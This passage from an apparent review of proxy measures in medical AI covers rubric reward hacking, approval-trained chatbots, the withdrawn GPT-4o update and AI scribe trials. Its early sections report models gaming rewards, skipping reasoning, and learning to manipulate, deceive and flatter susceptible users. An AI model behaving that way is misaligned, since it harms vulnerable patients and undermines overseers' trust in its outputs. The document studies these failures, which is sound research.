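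With the weak judge, the trained model was increasingly credited for criteria it had not met. Of the medical criteria that the judge newly marked as met, the three leading models unanimously rejected 39% early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. A common error by the weak judge was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

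Training the medical model with a stronger judge did not solve the problem. The three leading models chose its answers over the original model's for 85.8% of questions when they used the checklists, but chose the original model's for 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest the checklists left too much out. Criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that checked for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. The imbalance makes sense, because an author can list the facts an answer should include but can't foresee every way it might mislead. HealthBench's own criteria are more balanced, at 76.1% and 22.5%, so training on checklists written by physicians might do less harm. The evidence for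 this explanation is correlational, and the team had enough computing power for only one training run per setting.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows that missing criteria cannot be the whole explanation, since appropriateness improved when the researchers kept the same criteria and changed only how the judge applied them. But other results in the paper support Mahmoud and colleagues. The needless test was not penalised because no criterion mentioned it. And when the researchers added one criterion, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, appropriateness under the ordinary summed reward was 34.2 instead of 26.0, almost as large a gain as grouping brought.

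The paper discounts this result because the new criterion rewards nearly the same thing that the physician criteria test. That is a fair reason not to count the criterion as a general remedy, but the result still indicates that the original checklists left out something important. Both defects probably contribute. With ProRubric and the extra criterion together, appropriateness reached 43.1.

A faulty judge can also be enough to cause reward hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reliably produced it by giving a judge known biases. Among the proposed fixes, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random during training, while *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs the checklist before training.

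### Rewards for the form of an answer

Mishra, Awasthi and colleagues (2026) used a much cruder reward in *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models*. They wanted a small model to give fuller medical explanations, so they rewarded length up to 50 words, the share of words that were not repeats, and the presence of a full stop or similar mark. Answers of fewer than five words lost points. This reward gives the same score to "insulin lowers the level of sugar in the blood" and "insulin raises the level of sugar in the blood".

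After training on 2,000 medical prompts, the model's answers averaged 62.8 tokens (words or parts of words), up from 34.2, and 4.6 sentences, up from 2.1. The longer answers to five sample questions included useful additions, such as warning signs for a headache. The researchers noticed no loss of accuracy in this small sample, but they ran no medical benchmark and had no clinicians rate the answers. They acknowledge that the reward ignores correctness and safety. The study therefore shows how easily a reward can change the appearance of medical advice, but not whether the advice became better or worse.

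Models rewarded for correct answers can still skip the reasoning they were asked to show or put it in the wrong place. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, describe models that earned points for right answers to medical exam questions. The models were told to reason in a marked section before answering, but some put the answer there without any reasoning for a doctor to check. Tarek and Beheshti added penalties for both behaviours and report less gaming with good accuracy.

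### Training on users' approval

Developers can also ask users whether they liked an answer. A thumbs-up is often a reasonable proxy for benefit, since people tend to dislike wrong or useless answers. But patients rate an answer within seconds, while the harm from bad advice may take months to appear. A patient who wants to stop an unpleasant treatment may also prefer a chatbot that says they can.

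Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when chatbots are trained on user approval. The researchers used language models to play the users and rate the answers, then repeatedly trained the chatbots on those ratings. In one setting, users told a therapist chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. When all the simulated users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it within a few rounds, despite its earlier safety training. The models were small and are now two years old, so the work is mainly of historical interest.

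In a more realistic version, only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and still gave the other 98% appropriate advice. This earned more reward than treating everyone alike, because each group gave a thumbs-up to what it wanted. The result was the same when the descriptions did not identify the susceptible users as gullible. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.

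Standard tests missed the targeted behaviour. The chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original model on benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, but it improved the benchmark scores. Williams and colleagues also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. That helped in some settings, but a chatbot that had learned to lie about failed travel bookings began talking users out of booking instead.

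These experiments establish that rewarding a model for user approval can produce targeted harm. They cannot show how often this would happen in practice, because the researchers wrote the susceptible users' preferences into the simulation. The researchers ran no trial with real users, partly for ethical reasons.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A real case followed in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April because of the sycophancy. The post acknowledges that such behaviour can raise mental health concerns.

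User approval had affected both the training and the decision to release. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped to weaken the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, the company tested versions on a small number of users, who seemed to like the new one. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". Its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

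OpenAI's account is more credible because it describes the company's own failure, but it was an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI thought several changes may have combined to cause the problem. The company published no experiment that removed only the approval reward. ChatGPT was a general chatbot, not a medical product, although OpenAI noted that many people had begun to use it for deeply personal advice.

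Evidence on how rewarding approval affects health advice is less direct. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested finished language models in simulated emergency care, where a patient's wishes may conflict with medical guidelines. It suggests that training for user satisfaction may also train models to break those guidelines, but it did not vary the models' training. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise language models for users' well-being, cites reports of chatbots that kept affirming users' delusions. Those reports show serious harm in individual cases, but not which part of the training produced the behaviour. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one with an approval reward and one without, and have physicians rate health advice from both without knowing which copy wrote it.

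## Trials and time logs of tools bought to save clinician time

Hospitals seldom know how developers trained the AI tools they buy for clinicians, but they can see from time logs whether a tool saves time. On that measure, time spent carefully reviewing a draft counts against the tool. Randomised trials and log studies now show fairly well how much time the tools save, but there is much less evidence on the errors that clinicians miss.

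### How the logs count minutes

In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026) used data from Epic, whose software logs each user's actions and adds up the active time spent on each kind of task. The clock stops after five seconds without activity. The researchers added up the time each physician spent on a patient's note, then used shift schedules to split it into time during and after the shift.

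Under the five-second rule, the log counts nearly all the time a doctor spends typing a note, because she presses keys steadily. If she instead reads an AI draft for 40 seconds without scrolling or clicking, the log may leave out most of that time, as it does thinking done away from the screen. Replacing typing with reading could therefore make the time saved look larger than it is.

Studies of outpatient clinics usually convert the logs to a standard day of eight hours with patients, to compare full-time and part-time staff. A doctor who has four hours of appointments and spends 60 minutes on notes is recorded as spending 120 minutes. The conversion works badly for clinicians with very few appointments. If a doctor sees patients for one hour and does 90 minutes of paperwork that evening, the converted figure is 12 hours of evening work.

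A clinician's log also leaves out work done by other people. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a pilot in one emergency department that compared AI scribes with human ones. For adult patients, physicians spent an average of 4.3 minutes in the notes section with the AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with the human scribe. They also wrote more of the note themselves when they used AI. So an AI scribe that saves time for doctors who used to type their own notes can slow down doctors who had a human scribe.

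### The randomised trials

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to use one of two AI scribes (Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla) or to write notes as usual. The two-month trial began at UCLA in November 2024. The table gives the changes relative to the usual-care group.

| Measure | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
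|---|---|---|
| Time per note | −1.7% (not significant) | −9.5% |
| Burnout and work environment (10 to 50, higher is better) | +2.83 | +2.69 |
| Task load (0 to 400, lower is better) | −39.9 | −31.7 |
| Work exhaustion (0 to 4, lower is better) | −0.32 | −0.23 |

A hospital that chose between the two products by time per note would buy Nabla, although DAX Copilot did at least as well on all three measures of well-being. The trial was too small to show that DAX Copilot is better for burnout, and Nabla's results for task load and exhaustion narrowly missed statistical significance. Still, time per note was a poor guide to which product would leave physicians less exhausted.

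UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that Nabla users' time per note fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. Time per note also fell by 18 seconds in the usual-care group, which had no scribe, so the fall with Nabla was only 23 seconds larger. Without a control group, as in McLeod Health's pilot, all 41 seconds would have appeared to be Nabla's effect.

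Physicians used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, but the averages cover all visits. If the whole 23-second difference came from the visits in which physicians used Nabla, it would be about 78 seconds for each of those visits.

The second trial, reported in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), took place at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. Sixty-six clinicians, most of them physicians, received a scribe made by Abridge. They were randomly assigned to start in week 1, 7 or 13 of the 24-week trial, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. Abridge provided no funding.

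The main outcomes were well-being scores. Burnout, scored from 1 to 5, fell by 0.44 points, and 35.4% of clinicians had high work exhaustion with the scribe, compared with 56.1% without it. Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points, which did not meet the trial's threshold for significance.

According to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026), the scribe also cut time in notes by 21 minutes and work outside working hours by 30 minutes. Afshar and Baumann found that the conversion to a standard day had produced extreme values. The saving in note time was still about 20 minutes after they removed the highest 0.5% of values, but the after-hours saving fell to about 11 minutes and was no longer significant after they removed the highest 3%. A hospital manager who saw only the 30-minute figure would think much better of the product than the data justify.

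UW Health has since given the scribe to hundreds more clinicians and cut the number who use a virtual scribe service from 250 to 35, which reduced the health system's costs by $4.4 million. Judging by the emergency department pilot, some of the clinicians who lost that service may now spend longer on their notes.

Clinicians in both trials knew whether they had a scribe, so enthusiasm for a new tool may have improved their survey answers. Each trial took place in a single health system, and the Wisconsin trial admitted only people willing to use the technology. *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026) has since reported a randomised crossover trial, in which physicians used two products in turn. One product saved more time and left its users more satisfied, but both reduced burnout.

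The pooled evidence is still weak. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis that includes 13 studies of scribes, estimates the effect on documentation time at −0.24 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −1.10 to 0.61. That range fits either a large saving or a moderate increase. The meta-analysis's burnout results favour scribes on average, but the next hospital to try one might see no reduction in burnout.

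### Where the saved minutes go

The largest log study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, covers 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems. It compared changes in time use between the 1,809 who received a scribe and the rest. Per eight hours of scheduled patient care, clinicians with a scribe spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation but only 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system overall. Work outside scheduled hours fell by 3.1 minutes, but the change was not statistically significant. Clinicians at four of the five sites chose whether to have a scribe, so some of the difference may reflect who volunteered.

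About 2.6 of the 16 minutes seem to have gone to other tasks in the record. Rotenstein and colleagues did not measure which tasks these were, but they suggest that clinicians may have been checking notes for accuracy, answering messages or dealing with test results. If the time went into checking notes, it was well spent, but a hospital that looked only at total record time would still count it as a shortfall.

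Some of the time saved may have gone into more appointments. Clinicians with a scribe saw on average 0.49 more patients a week, although none of the five systems required them to. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* quotes a warning that health systems will waste the benefit if they pay for scribes by adding visits instead of improving care. Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025) share this worry in their commentary *Beyond human ears*, citing a study that found a saving of only 34 seconds per note, which higher patient targets and reviewing errors could easily use up.

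Spending less time on documentation does not necessarily shorten the visit. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, primary care clinicians saw simulated patients with and without an AI scribe. Documentation took up 36.3% of the encounter without the scribe and 11.2% with it, but the length of the encounter did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

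Emergency departments give a clearer view of work moving from one hour to another, because shifts have a fixed end. Preiksaitis and colleagues studied 10,344 visits managed by 100 physicians at Stanford between February 2025 and March 2026. A physician used the scribe in 18.2% of them. After adjustment for age, urgency and other differences, documentation during the shift was 72.6 seconds shorter per visit with the scribe, and documentation after the shift was 9.1 seconds longer. The net saving is

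72.6 − 9.1 = 63.5 seconds per visit.

Extra time after the shift therefore offset about an eighth of the time saved during it. The estimated fall in total record time was smaller still, at 56.6 seconds, with a margin of error of about 17 seconds.

The paper's headline figure of 24 minutes saved in an eight-hour shift assumes that the physician sees 20 patients and uses the scribe for all of them. Including after-shift work reduces the saving to about 21 minutes. Physicians actually used the scribe for fewer than four patients in 20, and at that rate the saving is about four minutes.

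The results are not randomised, because physicians decided at each visit whether to turn the scribe on. They used it more often for younger and less urgent patients, and may also have chosen visits they expected to be easy in ways the records do not show. To check for this, the researchers measured time spent on tasks such as ordering tests, which should also have fallen if physicians had simply picked easier visits. It largely did not. They also randomly shuffled the label for scribe use among each physician's visits 200 times, and the average effect disappeared, as expected. Both checks make a real saving more likely but do not rule out selection, and the paper describes its findings as associations.

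Preiksaitis and colleagues suggest that the extra 9.1 seconds may come from physicians doing their final edits after the shift. If they are right, checking the notes adds to after-hours time, which hospitals are trying to reduce. The notes were also 690 characters shorter with the scribe. The study did not assess their quality, so the missing text could have been padding or clinical detail.

### Errors in the notes

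Physicians in the UCLA trial reported that the drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies. They rated the frequency at an average of 2.7 on a five-point scale for DAX Copilot and 2.8 for Nabla. Omissions and wrong pronouns were the most common inaccuracies, according to UCLA Health. Physicians also reported one mild safety event.

The Wisconsin team used a language model to rate 7,966 notes on a five-point scale. The notes averaged 4.44 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness, and scored lowest, at 3.97, for combining information from different sources. These are good scores, but an average of 4.44 can still include a few notes with dangerous mistakes. The choice of judge is also a reason for some caution, because it strongly affected the measured damage in the checklist experiments.

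Topaz and colleagues cite overall error rates of about 1% to 3% for current scribes, and note that the figure depends on whether researchers count only invented facts or also count omissions. Scribes have recorded examinations that never took place and attributed a patient's words to the clinician. The speech recognition they depend on is also less accurate for Black patients than for White patients, so an average error rate can hide a higher one for some groups.

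Clinicians are supposed to catch such errors before they sign, but with older dictation software they sometimes missed them. Topaz and colleagues describe a case in which "normal vascular flow" became "no vascular flow" in the record and led to an unnecessary procedure, and another in which confusion over a tumour's location led to surgery in the wrong place. Brady (2026) reports in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that no malpractice case involving AI scribes is publicly known, though a physician and lawyer he interviewed warned that this doesn't mean there are none.

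These cases show that missed errors can cause serious harm, but not how common missed errors are. Surveys such as UCLA's cannot measure this because they count only the errors that clinicians noticed. A physician who barely reads her drafts will report fewer inaccuracies than a careful colleague, so a hospital's reported error rate could fall as its checking gets worse. An independent reviewer could find missed errors by comparing signed notes with the recordings, if the product keeps them. Researchers can also plant known errors in drafts and count how many get past clinicians, which neither the UCLA nor the Wisconsin trial set out to do.

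Notes written without AI are also imperfect. Topaz and colleagues cite a study of home nursing in which nurses left out of the record about half of the problems they discussed with patients. A scribe that captures most of these could produce a better record overall, even if it sometimes invents a finding. But the two kinds of error pose different risks. If a problem is missing from the record, the next doctor can still ask about it, but if the record includes an examination that never happened, she may think she doesn't need to do one.

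### Drafted replies to patients

AI drafting of replies to portal messages has a longer and less favourable record. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI drafting, published between 2023 and 2025. Live pilots ran mainly in Epic's inbox and often used GPT-4, so their results are now mostly of historical interest. Few clinicians used the drafts, and nearly all drafts needed editing before being sent. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies. Measured time savings were inconsistent, but many clinicians felt the drafts had lightened their work.

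These drafts could also be better written without being more accurate. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes a comparison in which health professionals rated replies by GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, above those of doctors for empathy and readability but found no significant difference in accuracy. Polished writing therefore does little to help the person checking a draft decide how closely to read it.

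The most recent large study, Dartmouth's *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), tests how closely drafts by several language models match what clinicians would write. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, the team analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians, and built a tool that estimates how much editing a draft would need. The drafts were often too long, lacked follow-up questions, and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details.

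The team measured how much physicians edited the drafts and left the time taken to future work. The announcement's claim that physicians may spend longer correcting drafts than writing replies from scratch therefore goes beyond its data. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, has given informed estimates of the effect on time, though these are not trial results. He says that colleagues save about 25% of their time on short messages. He thinks a physician may lose time if she has to change three quarters of a draft, and he guesses that the tools will bring a substantial benefit only when she has to edit less than 30%.

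One of Dartmouth's examples shows that a draft's worst fault can be an omission, which can be hard to spot. A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI's draft discussed adjusting her diet. Her physician instead asked whether she might be pregnant. A busy doctor who checked the draft for false statements might have found none and sent it.

The example also shows a weakness in counting edits, a common way to evaluate these tools. The pregnancy question is one short sentence, so it adds much less to the count than trimming three paragraphs of harmless advice. In daily use, a draft may go out unchanged because it is excellent or because the clinician did not read it, and a hospital that rewards a vendor for low editing rates cannot tell which from the rate alone. The Dartmouth team partly avoids this problem by comparing drafts with real clinicians'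 replies, not just counting what busy staff changed.

Better training seems to help. The team sorted the qualities of a good reply into eight themes, used software to improve replies on each theme, and trained models to prefer the improved versions. Dartmouth reports that adapting the models to how physicians communicate improved accuracy by 33% and reduced editing by 26%. Whether it also saves time or leaves fewer serious omissions will depend on how clinicians use the drafts.

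### Does choosing tools by time make errors more common?

Several careful studies found that scribes save modest amounts of time, but their drafts contain clinically important errors. The dictation cases show that clinicians sometimes sign notes containing such errors. Hospitals may make this more frequent by judging tools on seconds saved, but this is an inference. A direct test would give some clinicians a time target and others none, or have hospitals buy tools by different criteria, and then count the errors left in signed notes.

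There is good reason to suspect the effect, because some products help clinicians to check a draft. Amazon's HealthScribe, for example, links its notes to the transcript, as Topaz and colleagues describe. A physician who follows the links spends longer on the note, so the product could rank below one without links when the two are compared by time, as Steady ranked below Swift in the earlier calculation.

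The UCLA trial offers a little evidence against the suspicion. Nabla saved significantly more time than usual care and DAX Copilot did not, yet physicians rated inaccuracies as about equally frequent in both. If faster tools were generally much less accurate, a gap might have appeared. But the comparison covers only two products and relies on errors that physicians noticed. We also cannot tell from it whether Nabla's users saved time by typing less or by checking less.

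### The case for counting minutes

The best reason to buy these tools is that many clinicians are exhausted and paperwork is part of the cause. Both randomised trials found improvements in burnout or exhaustion. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a larger survey without a control group, had 263 participants from six health systems. After 30 days with a scribe, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%, and participants reported giving patients more of their attention.

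Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, interviewed 45 people and watched 16 hours of consultations in England. Clinicians using a scribe generally stopped typing and talked to the patient, which often improved the conversation. Cresswell and colleagues also cite a British study in which direct patient care time rose by 28% and consultations became 8.2% shorter. Patients interviewed in Wisconsin said their clinicians seemed more present and explained things more clearly, though only 20 of the 856 people invited took part.

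But the English clinicians had to say more of their reasoning aloud so that the software could capture it, and some of the notes were so generic that they were less help in remembering the patient. A time log would not record these effects.

Logs have a clear advantage over surveys, which can overstate the time a tool saves. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a pilot in which most clinicians believed that the scribe saved them hours of work a week outside clinic. The logs of its heaviest users showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. The survey and the logs covered different groups and kinds of work, so they need not match exactly, but a hospital that relied on the survey would probably have overestimated the time saved.

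That pilot saved time but did not significantly change burnout, whereas DAX Copilot users at UCLA reported less exhaustion despite no significant saving in time. Time logs are a reasonable way to check a vendor's promises about time savings, but a hospital that buys a scribe to relieve its staff has to ask them whether they feel better.

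## Surveys and message logs on patient portals, engagement and anxiety

Developers have trained AI on patients' engagement in at least three health programmes, all of which reach people through phone calls or an app rather than a hospital portal. The best-tested programme increased engagement and appears to have helped its users. The concern that pursuing engagement makes patients anxious is based mainly on surveys, portal logs and studies of smartwatch alerts. None of these studies tested an AI trained on engagement, so this harm is a hypothesis inferred from separate findings.

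### AI rewarded for engagement

ARMMAN, an Indian charity, sends short recorded health messages to the phones of pregnant women and new mothers, about 90% of whom live below the international poverty line. Roughly 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can phone women to encourage them, but there are far too few workers to phone everyone. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes SAHELI, an AI system that chose whom to phone. It went into use in April 2022 and served more than 350,000 mothers.

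SAHELI's reward was 1 for each week in which a woman listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and 0 otherwise. A model used details such as each woman's age, education and income to estimate how likely she was to listen the following week with and without a call. The system then ranked women by how much a call would add to their listening over time, and health workers phoned those at the top.

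A randomised trial split 9,000 women into three equal groups. One group received no calls. In each of the other two, health workers phoned 300 women a week for six weeks. One group's calls went to women chosen by a model trained to predict listening accurately, and the other's to women chosen by a model trained directly to increase it. Compared with no calls, the first model reduced the overall decline in listening by 10% and the second by 31%.

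A later study examined whether the women's health habits changed too. It surveyed 1,554 mothers three months after their due dates. Some had received a call chosen by SAHELI, while the others would have been chosen but were not phoned. The interviewers did not know which group each woman was in. Mothers who had received a call scored higher on still taking calcium pills (0.306 against 0.244) and on knowing their baby's birth weight. They also scored higher for iron pills (0.283 against 0.234), but that difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard, although the chapter presents it as significant.

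These gains are modest and self-reported, and they come from a survey that covered many topics. The health worker's call may also have changed behaviour directly, rather than through extra listening. Still, this is unusually good evidence that an AI trained on engagement can help people. *Beyond Listenership* (2025), which reports the later study, also cites earlier work by ARMMAN that linked regular listening to better health for mothers and babies.

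LowSalt4Life 2, an American trial for people with high blood pressure, uses a more doubtful proxy. When a participant arrives at a restaurant or grocery store, an algorithm decides whether to send a notification from the trial's app. The algorithm earns a reward if the participant opens the app within 30 minutes. The trial aims to get people to choose less salty food, but a phone cannot detect what they choose, and the researchers thought asking participants each time would burden them too much.

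In *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*, Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025) expect this proxy to fail for some participants over time. In the first months, opening the app is a reasonable sign that someone is thinking about salt. By the last month, a participant who has learned which foods to choose may no longer need the app. The algorithm would count each notification she doesn't open as a failure and might send her fewer reminders than she needs. The team accepted this risk, partly because people tire of notifications, and plans to examine the proxy after the trial. They will judge the app by sodium intake, so a rise in app use alone won't count as success.

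High engagement can occur without a measurable benefit. In *Effects of a Hypertension Management Mobile App on Urinary Sodium Excretion*, a randomised trial in patients with kidney disease, the median engagement rate was 96%, but blood pressure did not change significantly more in the app group than in the control group. Blood pressure was a secondary outcome, and the trial was small.

### What an opened result is worth

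Because a worried patient and a well-served patient can leave the same log, engagement can rise without any benefit to patients.

Suppose a clinic releases 1,000 routine blood results a month, of which 20 need prompt treatment. A nurse phones those 20 patients the same day. When the portal's notification reads "You have a new test result", 400 patients open theirs. The clinic changes the wording to "Important: your result needs attention", and 800 patients open theirs. Engagement on the clinic's dashboard rises from 40% to 80%, but the same 20 people get the same treatment on the same day. If 40 of the extra readers spend the evening worried and 60 write to the clinic, staff spend four hours replying, at four minutes a message.

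In a less reliable clinic, the same wording could be worth its drawbacks. Suppose the nurse overlooks five of the 20 patients, and any of those five who opens their result notices the problem and calls. On average, two of the five would call with the old wording and four with the new. Opening a result matters most when it changes a decision that would otherwise have gone wrong, and the log doesn't record whether it did.

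### Worry after immediate release

A US rule that took effect in April 2021 requires hospitals to make nearly all test results available to patients electronically as soon as they are ready. Many hospitals previously held back some results, such as those from biopsies, until a clinician could explain them. The rule concerns access rather than engagement, but its effects show what happens when many more people read results alone.

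Steitz, Turer and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results*, surveyed portal users at four American academic medical centres. Of the 8,139 respondents, 95.7% wanted results immediately, even before their clinician had seen them, as did 95.3% of those whose latest results were abnormal. Worry increased for 16.5% of people with abnormal results, compared with 5.0% of those with normal results.

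The survey probably overstates how popular immediate release is. Only 18.8% of those invited took part, all respondents had already used a portal to see results, and about two thirds had at least a four-year degree. The survey also had no comparison group of people who heard the same news by phone. Steitz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which abnormal results worried people who received them by phone or in person, so the portal may not have caused much of the additional worry.

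In a newer survey, patients were less worried after viewing their test results than before. Suresh, Steitz and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Anxiety About Immediately Released Laboratory Test Results*, questioned 13,898 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and used hospital records to confirm that they had viewed results. While waiting, 28.0% had been at least somewhat worried. After viewing, 4.6% were more anxious than before, and most of the rest felt better or no different. Of those who became more anxious, 79.5% still intended to open their next results immediately.

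In this survey, an abnormal result did not significantly raise the odds of becoming more anxious, which seems to contradict the 2023 survey. This may be because the 2023 survey relied on patients' own view of whether a result was normal, while Suresh and colleagues used the laboratory's flags, which can mark values only slightly out of range. Tests that might diagnose cancer did raise the odds, by about 55%. The patients rated their earlier worry after seeing their results, so relief or bad news could have affected their memory of it.

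In *Factors Associated With Portal and Telehealth Uptake and Use*, a study in a low-income community, many participants said that waiting for a clinician to contact them made them more anxious than receiving the results, even bad ones. *Patient and Health Care Provider Perspectives on Patient Access to Test Results*, a review, describes a Canadian survey that found no significant difference in anxiety after test results between portal users and non-users. Another review, *Capturing the Impact of Patient Portals*, lists less anxiety and fewer appointments among the reported benefits of online results.

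The averages include some patients who suffer badly. *Direct Release of Test Results to Patients Increases Patient Engagement*, a 2016 study, found that direct release increased both portal engagement and patients' use of care. It also describes a woman who received an abnormal cervical smear result on a Friday evening and believed until Monday that she had cancer. A hospital that measured only engagement would have counted her case as a success despite her distress.

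### Checking, messaging and notifications

Vanderbilt stopped delaying test results in January 2021. Steitz, Sulieman and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Immediate Release of Test Results to Patients*, studied the types of result that it had previously held back. Patients saw 40.3% of these results before their clinicians did, up from 10.4%. They sent a median of 146 messages a day within six hours of viewing one of these results, up from 77.5. The study covered one hospital during the pandemic and had no control group, and the researchers did not read the messages. Some of the extra messages may have been useful questions that patients would otherwise have asked weeks later.

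A second study, *Repeated Access to Patient Portal While Awaiting Test Results and Patient-Initiated Messaging* (Steitz, Turer and colleagues, 2025), used the hospital's portal logs to look for signs of worry. It analysed 968,774 results that 290,349 patients had viewed. The researchers counted a "refresh" whenever a patient awaiting a result looked at the list of results and left without opening one. Patients did this for 25.9% of results, and for the most-checked 1% of results, they did so about 16 times or more. Counting logins would make these repeated checks look like strong engagement.

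Among patients who had refreshed, 21.1% of viewed results were followed by a message from the patient within a day, compared with 13.8% among those who had not. Patients who refreshed also had more tests on order, but the link remained after the researchers adjusted for this and other differences. Each refresh was associated with a rise of about one percentage point in the chance of a message. The researchers did not ask patients why they refreshed. They suggest that refreshing may indicate worry, but note that it may also come from patients who are proactive about their care.

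Better explanations did little to reduce messages. In August 2024, Vanderbilt added a plain-language description and a simple graphic to common laboratory results. Steitz, Guide and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-Friendly Test Results and Patient-Initiated Messaging Among Adult Outpatients*, found that patients sent a message after 17.5% of viewed results before the change and 17.3% after it. For tests ordered in primary care, the adjusted fall was 0.8 percentage points. Patients may still have understood their results better, since people message their doctors for many reasons. This makes message counts, like logins, an ambiguous measure.

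Vanderbilt also turned off notifications of new results by default and let patients switch them on, a policy that an engagement target would discourage. According to Steitz and colleagues, the aim was to reduce distress and messages among people who would rather hear from a clinician first. In the portal logs, patients who had switched notifications on were more likely to refresh often. They chose the setting themselves, so this doesn't show that notifications made them check more often.

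### Alerts from smartwatches

Smartwatches can warn people of a possible health problem without being asked. *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals* followed up irregular-rhythm alerts in a study that gave Apple Watches to 6,765 adults. The alerts are meant to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Of the 76 people assessed after an alert, 32 reported anxiety about it. Of the 59 who then recorded at least one heart tracing with the watch, 52 had a normal rhythm.

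Those 52 alerts were not necessarily false, because atrial fibrillation comes and goes. The follow-up also led to five diagnoses, and treatment can prevent strokes in some patients. The alerts date from 2019, and there was no comparison group to show how anxious people would have been without them.

Extra monitoring may also lead to extra care. *Association of Wearable Device Use With Pulse Rate and Health Care Use* drew on 16,320 people already diagnosed with atrial fibrillation and matched wearable users with similar people who did not use them. Over 90 days, the users received more health care, especially procedures to correct the heart rhythm, but the two groups had similar pulse rates. People more troubled by their symptoms may be more likely both to buy a wearable and to seek a procedure, and matching on recorded characteristics cannot fully remove that difference. Pulse rate is also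 only a proxy for whether the extra care helped.

A commentary, *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?*, raises the opposite concern, that a watch that gives no alert may falsely reassure its wearer. *Technology engagement is associated with higher perceived physical well-being in stroke patients* reports that stroke patients who engaged more with their smartwatches felt physically better. The watch may have helped them, or people who feel well may find a watch easier to use.

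### Patients' ratings of AI replies and explanations

Hospitals can also judge AI by whether patients like what it writes. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System. Participants read replies to invented messages about a refill, a side effect and a possible cancer. The researchers randomly varied each reply's actual author and the author named to participants.

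On a five-point scale, participants rated the AI's replies 0.30 points higher for satisfaction and 0.43 points higher for feeling cared for. Satisfaction was 0.13 points lower when the label named AI as the author than when it named a human, regardless of who had written the text. A hospital that wanted only to maximise satisfaction would therefore let AI write the replies and not tell patients. Cavalier and colleagues reject that policy, arguing that patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from. Disclosure also lowered satisfaction only slightly.

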